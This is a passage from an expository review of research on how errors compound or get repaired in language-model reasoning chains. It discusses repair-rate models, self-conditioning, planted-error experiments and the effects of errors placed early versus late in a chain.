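The second premise is not generally true. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) planted errors in models' reasoning and found some self-correction in every model it tested. The frequency of self-correction is what matters for long chains, as a small calculation shows.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, proposes comparing LeCun's formula with a chain that moves between two states, on track and off track. Let $e$ be the chance that a step takes the reasoning off track and $r$ the chance that a step brings it back. If $u_t$ is the probability of being on track after $t$ steps, then

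$$u_{t+1}=(1-e)\,u_t+r\,(1-u_t).$$

The probability stops changing when departures and repairs balance, that is, when $e\,u=r\,(1-u)$, so it settles at $r/(e+r)$. Starting on track, the full solution is

$$u_t=\frac{r}{e+r}+\frac{e}{e+r}\,(1-e-r)^t.$$

The following table is an illustration with invented rates. It uses an error rate of 2% throughout.

| Repair rate per step | On track after 10 steps | After 50 | After 200 |
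|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 36% | 2% |
| 0.02 | 83% | 56% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 83% | 83% |

The repair rate hardly matters over ten steps, but over 200 it matters more than anything else. A model that takes ten steps on average to notice and fix an error still ends a 200-step chain on track five times in six. The illustration is optimistic, though, because it assumes that old errors are as easy to repair as new ones and that no error ever becomes impossible to repair.

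*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) adds the possibility of irreversible failure. In its model, which also uses illustrative numbers, 3% of clean steps introduce an error, and each step taken with an error in place has a 5% chance of ending in irreversible failure. Raising the repair rate from 0 to 25% increases the chance of surviving 100 steps from about 0.1 to about 0.6. Survival again decays exponentially, but at the higher repair rate it halves only about every 150 steps. For a chain of thought, the obvious irreversible event is the final answer.

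Measured repair rates are scarce and mostly concern agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents that had recovered from one error recovered from 56.8% of later errors without help, and from 76.0% when the later error was of the same type. These figures are shares of errors, whereas $r$ is a rate per step, so they can't replace it in the formula directly. A rate of 0.1 per step would repair about 57% of errors within eight steps, so the illustrative figure is at least plausible for agents. But agents often get error messages from their tools, while a model working through a word problem has only its own text to go on.

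Access to evidence doesn't guarantee repair either. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample leaves out every run that an agent rescued, so the figures don't show how common repair is. They do suggest that when repair fails, it is often because agents overlook evidence already in the record.

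### Tokens, steps and the size of a step

The other premise, constant accuracy, is weakest for tokens. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that only a minority of tokens are decisive, such as factual claims, logical operators and changes of topic. The rest follow from grammar and from what the text has already established, and a slip in one of them usually does no harm. With $k$ key tokens among $n$, they replace LeCun's formula by

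$$P(\text{correct})\approx(1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k},$$

where $e_{\text{non}}$, the error rate on ordinary tokens, approaches zero as the context grows. Suppose 90 of 1,000 tokens are key, each with a 1% error rate, and the others are safe. The chance of a correct answer is then about 40%, against 0.004% when all 1,000 tokens carry the same risk.

This is still exponential decay if the key tokens remain a fixed share of the text. Arbuzov and colleagues get a slower decline by assuming that $k$ grows more slowly than $n$. If $k$ grows like $\log n$, the chance of success falls as a power of $n$. If $k$ stops growing once the text has established the main facts, the chance stops falling. They offer this slower growth as a hypothesis, and the figure they cite, that 5 to 10% of tokens are key, is a share of the text and doesn't show that $k$ grows more slowly than $n$. They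 also acknowledge that nobody has measured $k$ and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

The 9% estimate counts tokens whose prediction depends on distant context, but a token in a chain of thought can decide the answer without being one of these. In "23 − 20 = 3", the 3 depends only on the few characters before it, and everything afterwards depends on the 3. A page of arithmetic may contain very few digits that can be wrong without affecting the answer. The argument is therefore a good reply to the claim that long texts must fail, but it is much less useful for predicting how a ten-step calculation will go.

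Even for steps, $p$ depends on how finely the model divides the problem. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, treat reasoning as a series of choices. They derive that the error in choosing among $m$ options grows in proportion to $m^{2/d}$, where $d$ is the effective number of dimensions of the model's internal representation of the text. One choice among $N$ answers can be split into $n$ choices among $m$ options each, with $m^n=N$, and the errors of the $n$ steps then add up to at most a multiple of $n\,m^{2/d}$. Here is what this gives for 4,096 possible answers and $d=3$, a value chosen for easy arithmetic:

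| Steps | Options per step | Relative error bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | 256 |
| 2 | 64 | 32 |
| 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 6 | 4 | 15.1 |
| 12 | 2 | 19.0 |

Splitting helps a lot at first, because each choice becomes much easier. Beyond about six steps, the gain per step no longer makes up for the extra chances to fail. Under $p^t$, by contrast, more steps can only hurt, because $p$ stays fixed as $t$ grows. The formula suits a task with a set number of equally difficult steps, but is unsuitable for comparing a short solution with a long solution to the same problem.

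### Self-conditioning

Sinha and colleagues built a task of just that kind, in which the model keeps a running total of numbers from a supplied dictionary. In the main experiment, the model received one word per turn and had to answer without writing any reasoning. The Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested had 4 to 32 billion parameters, and all but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Under the compounding formula, that corresponds to an average accuracy of at most about 95.5% per turn.

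The first turn slightly overstates the models' ability, because the total starts at zero and the answer is just the number in the dictionary. The models could look up numbers or add two of them almost perfectly over many turns when they did either task on its own. They struggled when they had to do both while carrying a total forward. Larger models stayed accurate for considerably more turns.

Accuracy per turn, which doesn't penalise a model for inheriting a wrong total, also fell as the task went on. The growing length of the text alone might have confused the model, or the model's own mistakes might have made further mistakes more likely. To separate these possible causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen proportion of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

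Length and earlier errors both reduced accuracy. With an entirely correct history, smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect in this condition. But accuracy at turn 100 fell as the proportion of wrong answers in the history rose, even for the largest models. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning.

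Their explanation is that a model tends to continue its context plausibly. Worked examples in a prompt rely on the same tendency, so a history full of wrong totals is in effect a set of worked examples with wrong answers.

Work on agents has found something similar. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) recorded a failed tool call and its error message in the transcripts of six small models. When the models then wrote their most probable next action, they reproduced the failed call exactly in 19% of cases, up from 0% before the failure. Most of the effect came from having the call in the text, and the content of the error message made little difference. Wang and colleagues also cite observational data on a coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Failed edits are more common on hard tasks, so difficulty could explain part of that gap.

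*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple formula for the intuition. If every earlier error adds a little to the chance of another, an initial error rate $\bar q$ grows to about

$$q_t\approx\bar q\,(1+c)^{t-1}$$

at step $t$, where $c$ measures the effect of earlier errors. With $\bar q=1\%$ and $c=0.02$, the rate is 2.6% at step 50 and 7.1% at step 100. The paper presents the formula as qualitative and does not fit it to data.

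Self-conditioning makes a model less likely to recover after a mistake, but it does not make the first mistake come sooner, because until then the history contains no mistakes. The chance of a completely correct run is therefore unchanged, since it depends only on accuracy after a clean history. In the earlier illustration, cutting the repair rate from 0.1 to 0.02 lowers the long-run chance of being on track from 83% to 50%, even though a clean chain goes wrong just as often as before.

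### Reasoning models and the length of error-free work

Self-conditioning disappeared in the Qwen3 models when Sinha and colleagues switched on the models' "thinking" mode, which makes them write a long chain of thought before each answer. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting did not remove self-conditioning. Gemma3 models still got worse as the share of faulty step-by-step solutions in their history rose, although this test was less clean because an experimenter has to invent flawed reasoning for each wrong answer.

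Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to solve the task rather than continue the text. Alternatively, the models may have benefited because the software deletes the reasoning from previous turns. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. When the researchers read the reasoning, they found that the models did not refer back to their earlier answers, so the models seem to have bypassed the old errors instead of correcting them. This leaves open what happens to a mistake inside the current chain of thought, which the software does not delete. The later discussion of correction covers whether training also teaches models to repair mistakes within a chain.

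Hiding old errors also helps models without a thinking mode. Keeping only the most recent turns in view markedly improved their accuracy, though this works only when those turns contain everything the model needs. For agents, hiding errors can backfire because removing a mistake from the record does not remove its consequences (*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, 2026).

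Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could complete in a single turn while getting the final sum right at least 80% of the time. Without a chain of thought, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 completed no more than six. Among the reasoning models of 2025, GPT-5 completed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent and never repaired, GPT-5 would have made about one error in 10,000 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet about one in 2,000. Models have improved a great deal since, so these numbers mainly show how much reasoning before the answer already helped in 2025.

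The more recent *Odysseys* (2026) measures success under a step budget instead. On a set of hard web tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had a success rate of 44.5% at 100 steps and 76.5% at 200. This doesn't contradict $p^t$, because a budget limits the number of steps allowed and doesn't change how many a task requires. It does show that a longer run can help when the model uses the extra steps to finish work or try again.

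Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, returned to simple repeated steps and scored their parts separately. Qwen3-8B, without thinking mode, processed 400 records one at a time. For each record, it had to write a running count, add two numbers and say whether the record's code had appeared before. Over 20 runs, the count was never wrong. The error rate for local work such as the sums showed no clear trend, but errors in recognising repeated codes rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. Part of the rise came from repeats further back in the text, and part from new codes that the model wrongly reported as old. An assumption of constant accuracy would therefore suit the count but not the recognition of repeated codes.

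Serval then added 10 to the count at one point in the model's history. In all 20 runs, the model carried on from the wrong number and had still not corrected itself when checked 16 to 20 steps later. When a reminder of the true count came before every later message, all 20 runs returned to the right number within two steps. Without the reminders, the model did not act on the evidence in its history, where the earlier counts were still present and the altered one broke the sequence.

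### A missed edge

The same thing happens in reasoning that has no running total. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) asks models to find a route through a graph, a set of numbered points with one-way connections called edges. One small example has the edges 2→3, 4→1, 3→6, 5→4 and 5→3, and asks for a path from 5 to 6. The answer is 5→3→6. If a model overlooks 5→3, it will go from 5 to 4 to 1, find that 1 leads nowhere, and report that there is no path. Each move follows a real edge, and the conclusion would be right if 5→3 were not on the list.

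DeepSeek-R1 failed in much this way on large graphs. Rameshkumar and colleagues read its reasoning on 20 problems where it had wrongly reported that no path existed. In 15 of them, it left out a necessary edge partway along, although it had stated that edge earlier. In 5, it overlooked one of the two edges leaving the starting point and so missed a whole branch of the search. It invented an edge in only 2. After leaving out an edge, the model searched the wrong branch correctly. Invented edges were much more common when R1 gave a wrong path instead of none, appearing in 16 of 20 cases, usually together with an omission.

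These errors are hard to catch because checking the steps one by one won't reveal them. Unlike a wrong sum, which can be caught by redoing the arithmetic, a missing edge shows up only if the model rereads the right part of the problem statement. Nothing in particular prompts it to do so, since "no path" is a possible answer to such a question.

The accuracy of all the models in the study collapsed as the required search grew deeper. It also fell on long graphs with no branches, where the model only has to keep finding the next edge. But when the researchers listed the edges in the order of travel, every model was nearly perfect on these unbranched graphs, although the number of steps was the same. The chains had failed because each edge was hard to find in a jumbled list, so the number of steps would have predicted the results badly, even though the drop on long graphs looks like compounding.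 The close reading covers only R1's failures, and the models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates and the point of collapse may be out of date.

### Does a disturbance fade?

In these examples an error persists or grows. A theoretical result from 2026 describes conditions under which a disturbance shrinks instead. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, consider a change to the input, such as a reworded prompt, and ask how far it can alter the outcome of a chain with $K$ steps. They represent the problem as a vector $x$ and the state of the reasoning after step $k$ as $h_k=f(h_{k-1},x)$, so that each step uses both the previous state and the original problem. They assume that a difference in the previous state carries over multiplied by at most $\gamma$, and a difference in the problem by at most $C$. If the rewording shifts $x$ by $\delta$, the final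 state shifts by $\varepsilon_K$, where

$$\|\varepsilon_K\|\le\left(A\gamma^K+\frac{C}{1-\gamma}\,(1-\gamma^K)\right)\|\delta\|$$

and $A$ is the size of the initial shift in the state relative to $\delta$.

When $\gamma$ is below 1, the initial shift fades because each step multiplies it by $\gamma$. But the model also uses the reworded problem at every step, which adds a new disturbance. As $K$ grows, the bracket therefore approaches a nonzero limit, $C/(1-\gamma)$. If shifts of up to $R$ leave the answer unchanged, the bound guarantees an unchanged answer in an endless chain only for rewordings no larger than $R(1-\gamma)/C$. Wang and colleagues conclude that more steps dampen the effect of a disturbed input but cannot remove it.

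The algebra supports this conclusion less than it may seem to. The bracket is a weighted average of $A$ and $C/(1-\gamma)$, with more weight on $C/(1-\gamma)$ as $K$ grows, so the bound falls only if $A$ is larger than $C/(1-\gamma)$. For example, if $\gamma=0.5$ and $C=1$, the limit is 2. Over the first three steps, the bound falls from 3.5 to 2.75 to 2.375 if $A=5$, but rises from 1.5 to 1.75 to 1.875 if $A=1$. The theorem defines $A$ by the state after the first step, and the paper's own assumption makes $A$ at most $C$, so the bound rises. Also, an upper limit above zero allows some effect to remain but doesn't prove that any does.

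The better evidence comes from an experiment in which Wang and colleagues told four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to reason in an exact number of steps, from 1 to 16, and measured how much their answers varied between differently worded prompts. For these small models and this range of lengths, adding steps reduced the variation until it levelled off, but did not eliminate it.

That result should not be applied to mistakes made partway through a chain. If the problem is unchanged, the same mathematics implies that nothing adds to a mistake in the state, and that it shrinks to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size at each step. But an extra 10 in a running total is still an extra 10 after a hundred correct additions, which corresponds to $\gamma=1$, and overlooking one edge in a graph can change the answer from a path to "no path". Shrinking is a reasonable assumption for differences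 in wording, because many phrasings lead to the same solution, but in exact calculation a correct step passes on the whole error.

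## What models do when an error is planted in their reasoning

A chain of thought that contains an error reaches the right answer only if the model corrects the error or stops relying on it. In experiments with planted errors, recovery has ranged from almost complete to almost none, sometimes for the same model. Much of this variation probably comes from which errors the experimenters planted and how much correct reasoning they left around them.

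### Short solutions with one thing wrong

In their test with partly written GSM8K solutions, Aravindan and Kejriwal compared 13 models on five kinds of corruption, with 100 problems for each.

| Corruption | Example of the altered text | Average accuracy, clean → corrupted | Largest loss, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | 42 + 14 = 54 | 96.4% → 78.4% | 58 (Ministral 3B) |
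| Changed unit | 16 lots of 10 minutes make 9,600 seconds | 94.8% → 86.2% | 33 (Ministral 3B) |
| False opinion | A note that the problem's author thinks 14 − 12 = 4 | 96.4% → 93.5% | 17 (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| Skipped steps | "Therefore, the answer is:" straight after the first step | 95.2% → 93.0% | 15 (Ministral 3B) |
| Irrelevant additions | A remark about average goals per game in professional hockey | 97.8% → 97.4% | 6 (Ministral 3B) |

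Wrong calculations did by far the most harm. In one problem, Mark has 14 buttons, gets three times as many from a friend and then gives away half of the total. The total should be 42 + 14 = 56, but the corrupted partial solution gave 54. GPT-4o-mini halved 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. In another problem, the corrupted text contained 40 − 7 = 89. Gemini 3 Flash worked out 33 and called the earlier figure a typo. Mistral Large wrote that it would review the partial solution and correct any mistakes, then gave 33 without mentioning the 89.

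Small models lost the most accuracy. Ministral 3B fell from 80% to 22% and Gemma 3 4B from 95% to 39%. Two models with 8 billion parameters lost 29 and 35 percentage points. Qwen3-235B lost only 3 and GPT-5.2 lost 7, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash lost nothing. Aravindan and Kejriwal fitted a line to these results, in which a tenfold increase in parameters raises the ratio of corrupted to clean accuracy by 0.19 for wrong calculations, 0.07 for changed units and 0.03 or less for the other kinds of error. The line depends partly on guessed sizes for the closed models. Among the open models above 100 billion parameters, the losses follow no clear order by size. Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion, lost 5 points and Mistral Large, with 675 billion, lost 8. Most of the benefit of size therefore seems to come below 100 billion parameters.

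The changed units, however, are mathematically valid. In the example in the table, David needs 160 minutes, or 9,600 seconds, to wash some windows. GPT-4o-mini answered 9,600, which counts as wrong because the question asks for minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5, told that 3 hours make 10,800 seconds, went back to 180 minutes and solved the problem, but it also wrongly called the figure in seconds incorrect. This part of the experiment therefore tests whether a model returns to the unit in the question. Aravindan and Kejriwal advise caution here because many of the questions do not name a unit.

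With the false opinions, the correct equation stayed in the text, so the models only had to ignore the sentence after it, and most did. Ministral 3B adopted the false result in the table and answered 4. Ministral 8B made a different error on a problem about someone who did 30 squats yesterday and adds 5 each day. The correct answer for the day after tomorrow is 45, but after a note that the author thinks 40 + 5 = 4, the model treated the daily increase as itself growing by 5 and answered 60. The note changed how the model interpreted the problem, even though the model never used the false equation.

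Skipped steps and irrelevant additions caused little trouble except in the smallest models. Most of the larger models wrote the missing steps or ignored the extra remarks. However, 100 problems are too few to measure small differences reliably. Suppose five problems go from right to wrong under a corruption and none goes the other way. Even if the corruption had no effect, so that changes in either direction were equally likely, a split this lopsided would occur 6% of the time. Losses of five points or fewer, which include most of those among the larger models, may therefore be due to chance. The significance marks in the results do not help, because they flag GPT-4o-mini's 4-point loss from irrelevant additions but not its 25-point loss from wrong calculations.

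### Harder problems, larger effects

GSM8K is easy for most of these models, and a model that can solve a problem without the written steps may not depend on a wrong one. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested how much this matters by running the standard test on chains that a model had written itself on the way to a correct answer. Gemma-2-9B carried the error through to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects) and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks). Its ordinary accuracy fell across the same three sets, from 86.5% to 74.8% to 57.9%.

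The planted errors also differed between the sets, with wrong numbers on GSM8K and false statements on the other two, so Jia and Mu swapped them. False statements on GSM8K then led to wrong answers only 6.5% of the time, while wrong numbers in BIG-Bench Hard's multi-step arithmetic did so 64.5% of the time. The difficulty of the problem therefore mattered much more than the kind of error. The BIG-Bench Hard figures are probably too high, because the automatic scoring misread some answers that were words or letters. In a random sample, human annotators put error propagation on BIG-Bench Hard at 24%, compared with 44% from the automatic labels, but they still found more of it than on MMLU (15%) or GSM8K (none).

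Llama 3.1 8B's results in the two studies look contradictory. It lost 35 points to wrong calculations in Aravindan and Kejriwal's experiment, but in Jia and Mu's, only 12.4% of its continuations followed the error on the same set of problems. The results differ partly because Jia and Mu kept only questions the model had already solved. The text containing the error may also matter. GSM8K's own solutions are terse, and the corrupted versions tend to end at the wrong result, which the next step needs. A model's own chain usually repeats facts and intermediate values, which gives the model more information for recovering from the error.

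### Reasoning models continuing their own chains

The nine models that von Recum and colleagues tested had both advantages, since each continued from its own chain on problems that all nine had solved. They were also reasoning models. On nearly all the mathematics problems, most models still got a majority of the eight continuations right, whichever of the seven changes the researchers made and at whichever of the five points. Results were similar on the science and logic problems. The smallest model, a DeepSeek-R1 distillation with 1.5 billion parameters, was the weakest throughout.

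In a harsher version of the experiment on the logic problems, von Recum and colleagues inserted a wrong step 30% of the way through the reasoning, then added up to four more, letting the model write a paragraph between each. QwQ-32B and EXAONE-Deep-32B were 99.8% accurate after one wrong step and 99.1% after five. The 7-billion-parameter R1 distillation fell from 94.2% to 84.9%, and the 1.5-billion one from 63.4% to 45.6%. So in the strongest models, five errors in the context did not cause the self-conditioning that larger models without reasoning training showed in the running-total experiments.

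The models needed extra text to recover. The table shows the median change in chain length across the nine models and the effect of adding the word "Wait" right after the alteration.

| Change to the chain | Change in length | Gain from "Wait" at 10% of the chain | Gain from "Wait" at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct step from another model | +6% | 0.6 points | 0.1 points |
| Paraphrase of everything so far | −37% | 3.0 | 0.2 |
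| Random characters | +18% | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| Paragraph from Wikipedia | +158% | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Wrong step | +16% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Invented mathematical fact | +20% | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Opening of an unrelated chain | +35% | 20.5 | 6.7 |

A plausible mathematical error lengthened the chains much less than a paragraph of Wikipedia text did. The medians do not show one outlier, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, whose chains grew to about five times their original length even after a correct step. Its extra text can hardly all be a response to errors, and it raises the averages that von Recum and colleagues report, such as the increase of more than 200% after Wikipedia text.

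### Expressions of doubt

Von Recum and colleagues noticed that the models' continuations often included something like "Wait, no, that's not quite right" soon after the change. To measure this, they had a language model classify whether each of the next 20 sentences expressed doubt about the earlier reasoning. In undisturbed chains, 15.3% of sentences did. The share rose sharply after every kind of change except paraphrasing, most after noise and misleading insertions, and returned to normal within about five sentences. The share of doubting sentences was slightly higher in continuations that ended in a correct answer. They conclude that doubt is a central means of recovery, but such a slight difference is modest support for that.

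Their other main evidence is that paraphrasing the chain lowered accuracy more consistently than any of the errors, even though the second model that paraphrased it kept the content the same. The paraphrase removed most of the hedging, leaving only 6.8% of sentences expressing doubt. The models continued in that style, expressing doubt in 7.6% of the sentences they wrote next, and seven of the nine also finished sooner. Von Recum and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the models losing the habit of checking themselves and stopping too early.

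Other causes may have contributed. The paraphrase replaced everything before the cut, whereas the other changes affected a single step. GPT-5.1 compared samples of the paraphrases with the originals and judged 7% in mathematics and 8% in logic not to be equivalent, so some had probably lost information. Llama-Nemotron-8B and Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote much longer chains after a paraphrase, which does not fit the explanation that models stopped early. Missing doubt was probably not the whole problem either, because restoring it with "Wait" recovered only 3 points at the earliest cut and almost nothing at the latest.

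"Wait" also did little for the planted errors themselves, adding about one point or less, because the models already recovered from nearly all of them. Mistakes that models often fail to repair are a better test of doubt. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, collected 2,017 errors that four models without reasoning training had made on their own in mathematics problems. The models had to state their confidence after each step. Theron cut each chain at its first wrong step, set the stated confidence to either 10% or 95%, and let the model continue. The models reached the correct answer more often at 10% than at 95%, by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points depending on the model.

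So an expression of doubt can cause a model to recover, even from its own errors. However, placing the same low confidence figure after a correct step lowered the share of correct answers by up to 22.8 points, because the models abandoned sound reasoning. A cue that raises accuracy by 20 points after wrong steps and lowers it by 20 after correct ones helps overall only if more than half of the steps it follows are wrong. When the models reported their own confidence, it averaged at least 95% at the step where they went wrong, so their own figures were almost no help in identifying which steps to doubt.

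Models can also reach the right answer without expressing any doubt in their written reasoning. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, placed a wrong sum, such as 3 + 4 = 6, at the start of a model's reasoning. In one example, a 32-billion-parameter R1 distillation carried the error through its whole chain, concluded that the result was $20, and then gave the correct answer of $18. Three R1 distillations recovered in this way on 55 to 78% of GSM8K problems and openly corrected the error on fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B openly corrected it more often, on 43% of GSM8K problems and 82% of a harder set.

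Phan and colleagues use the term "hidden self-correction" for a right answer that follows a wrong chain. The model might instead have ignored the chain and solved the problem again while writing its answer. They tried to rule this out by hiding the question and by forcing the answer to begin with "Based on my thinking above", and the pattern persisted. Neither control is conclusive, since a chain can restate enough of the problem for the model to solve it again. When the 8-billion-parameter distillation reached a wrong conclusion on GSM8K without interference, it gave the right answer only about 11% of the time. Those problems were presumably harder, but the gap is another sign that tests with planted errors can overstate how well a model recovers from its own mistakes.

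### Foreign thoughts at the start

A much bleaker picture comes from Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, who placed text from elsewhere at the very start of a model's reasoning. They used problems from mathematics, science and programming, among them a question about a polynomial $p$ of degree 5 that satisfies $p(n)=n/(n^2-1)$ for $n=2,\dots,7$. The task is to find $p(8)$, which is 3/56. They gave the models four kinds of unhelpful thought:

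- uninformative rambling, such as "let me break this down step by step" with no content after it;
- an irrelevant thought that solves a different problem altogether, for instance about photosynthesis;
- a misdirecting thought that solves a slightly different problem, here $p(6)$ for a polynomial of degree 3;
- an incorrect thought that attacks the right problem and reaches a wrong answer, here 1/9.

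Another model had written most of these thoughts while actually trying to solve a problem. Yang and colleagues used the irrelevant and misdirecting ones both in full and cut to 10% of their length. In every case they left the reasoning unfinished, so the model being tested could notice what was wrong and start again.

When asked directly, the R1 distillations, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, could mostly recognise unhelpful thoughts, and the large ones were almost perfect on irrelevant thoughts. They had serious trouble only with incorrect thoughts. When the same thoughts were planted in the models' own reasoning, accuracy fell for every kind of thought, by as much as 92% of its original value, which would take a model from 80% correct to about 6%.

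Larger models coped worse with short irrelevant thoughts. The smallest R1 distillation scored 1.3 times as high as the largest when the reasoning began with 10% of an irrelevant chain, and two other families of reasoning models showed a similar pattern. Yang and colleagues read 30 failures of the 70-billion-parameter model and found that it continued with the irrelevant topic in 28. In 29 of the 30, it paused at least once to reconsider, but only within that topic. This is the kind of doubt that von Recum and colleagues counted, and here it did not help. Among 30 successes, the model noticed the wrong topic during its reasoning in 16, returned to the question in its final response in 9, and got the answer by chance in 5.

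Telling the models in advance to look for mistakes changed almost nothing. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after the foreign thought raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points for the incorrect and the full-length misdirecting thoughts, though the models still reached at most about half of their usual accuracy with these. For the other thoughts, it raised accuracy by 2 to 13 points.

### Why one study finds recovery and the other collapse

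The models alone cannot explain the difference, because several R1 distillations and EXAONE-Deep-32B appear in both studies. Who wrote the text is not the main explanation either. Von Recum and colleagues also had QwQ-32B take over chains begun by a much weaker model, the 1.5-billion-parameter distillation, that were sound apart from one of the seven changes. QwQ-32B succeeded on 97.1% of problems, only about two points below the 99.3% it reached when continuing its own chains.

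The text around the damage probably matters more. In most of von Recum and colleagues' tests, at least some of the model's own correct reasoning came before the altered step, and the damage was one step or one paragraph. Yang and colleagues left no correct reasoning in the chain, and even a tenth of a long chain can run to several paragraphs. Their full-length thoughts also end with a stated answer, which a model can copy without further reasoning.

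Experiments on chains that failed without a planted error suggest that the amount of wrong text matters. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) took wrong solutions to problems that the models could sometimes solve, kept the first 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%, and sampled 32 continuations from each. Accuracy dropped as more of the wrong solution was kept. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) did something similar with Qwen3-4B's failed attempts at a 2026 mathematics competition. Continuations from early in a failed chain often succeeded, but beyond a certain point the success rate fell sharply and stayed low. Part of this decline must arise because some early cuts come before the mistake, leaving the model nothing to recover from. But after a mistake, further text built on it also seems to make recovery less likely.

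The choice of problems also widened the gap. Von Recum and colleagues kept only problems that every model had solved, including the smallest, so the problems were well within a 32-billion-parameter model's ability. Yang and colleagues did not filter for success, and their incorrect thoughts cover only questions that a 1.5-billion-parameter model had got wrong at least once in five attempts. Jia and Mu's results suggest that harder problems alone would produce more failures. The scoring also differs. Von Recum and colleagues' majority score hides occasional failures that average accuracy would show, but it would still reveal a collapse to a few per cent.

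Although the studies' main results differ, an unrelated line of thought near the start is a weakness in both experiments, even for models that easily reject a wrong calculation. In von Recum and colleagues' logic problems, adding "Wait" raised the majority score by 20.5 points when the opening of an unrelated chain was inserted at the 10% mark. Since no score can exceed 100%, the models must have averaged below 80% there without the cue. EXAONE-Deep-32B, otherwise among the most robust models, had particular trouble with these openings.

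The findings also differ on the remedy. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the cue helped much less with irrelevant thoughts than with incorrect ones. The length of the inserted text may explain this. Von Recum and colleagues inserted a single unrelated sentence, so a model that reconsiders still has its own work on the real problem just above. If the insertion is several paragraphs about photosynthesis, the model may reconsider those instead.

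### Early errors and late errors

An early mistake would be expected to do more harm than a late one because more steps build on it. Von Recum and colleagues found this in their reasoning models, and Jia and Mu found it in Gemma-2-9B, where errors a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through led to wrong answers in 33.5%, 27.4% and 22.5% of cases. The number of remaining steps accounts for part of that decline. Errors spread in 19.7% of cases when one or two steps remained and in 41.0% when nine or more remained, although long chains also tend to come from harder problems.

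Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, make the strongest claim for the importance of the first step. They split the chains of two reasoning models at the word "Alternatively", which often marks a change of approach, and treated everything before it as the first step. To judge that step, they made the model answer immediately after it. When that answer was wrong, the accuracy of the complete chain was 40% lower on average. This is a correlation, and a difficult question can cause errors in both the first step and the final answer. To reduce this problem, though not eliminate it, they grouped the questions by difficulty and still found a large drop in each group.

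They also planted errors, which lowered the score of a 7-billion-parameter R1 distillation from 94.8% to 28.5% and that of Qwen3-8B from 71.4% to 37.0%. But the "first step" in this test was the model's final summary of a correct solution, moved to the front, with the answer changed by 1 or 10. The models were reading an almost complete solution, so the error came late in the reasoning even though it appeared early in the text.

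Their benchmark, LaBoR, is a fairer test of early mistakes. It pairs 53 competition questions with faulty first steps written by the 7-billion-parameter distillation, using only steps from which two R1 distillations had failed to recover. Most of the eight models tested lost between 3.7% and 11.4%, though a 3.7% loss is only about two questions. The largest, Qwen3-235B, lost nothing. A wrong first step does reduce performance, but far less than the correlation implied.

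Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) claim the opposite in *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* and call their finding "late-stage fragility". They changed numbers in GSM8K solutions by Qwen2.5-7B, a model without reasoning training, and had it continue from the altered text. In four-step solutions, an error in the second step lowered accuracy by 15 points, one in the third by 30 and one in the fourth by 52. They attribute this to the model becoming committed to its line of reasoning, so that it stops checking it.

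A simpler explanation is that the last step calculates the answer, so the model has no later step in which to notice an error there and only has to repeat the number. In the same experiment, errors that reversed an operation, such as plus to minus, lowered scores by 18 points in the second step of a three-step solution, but by 44 points in the second and last step of a two-step solution. If commitment grew with each step, the two drops should have been similar. This explanation also fits Liao and colleagues' altered summaries, where the model likewise receives a wrong final result and often accepts it.

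A discrepancy in the results also weakens the evidence for late-stage fragility. An appendix to the same work reports that changed numbers caused losses of 59.9, 60.5 and 61.7 points at the second, third and fourth steps, far more than in the main results. Zhang and colleagues do not explain the difference. In the appendix, reversed operations still do more harm at later steps, but the harm from changed numbers hardly varies with position.

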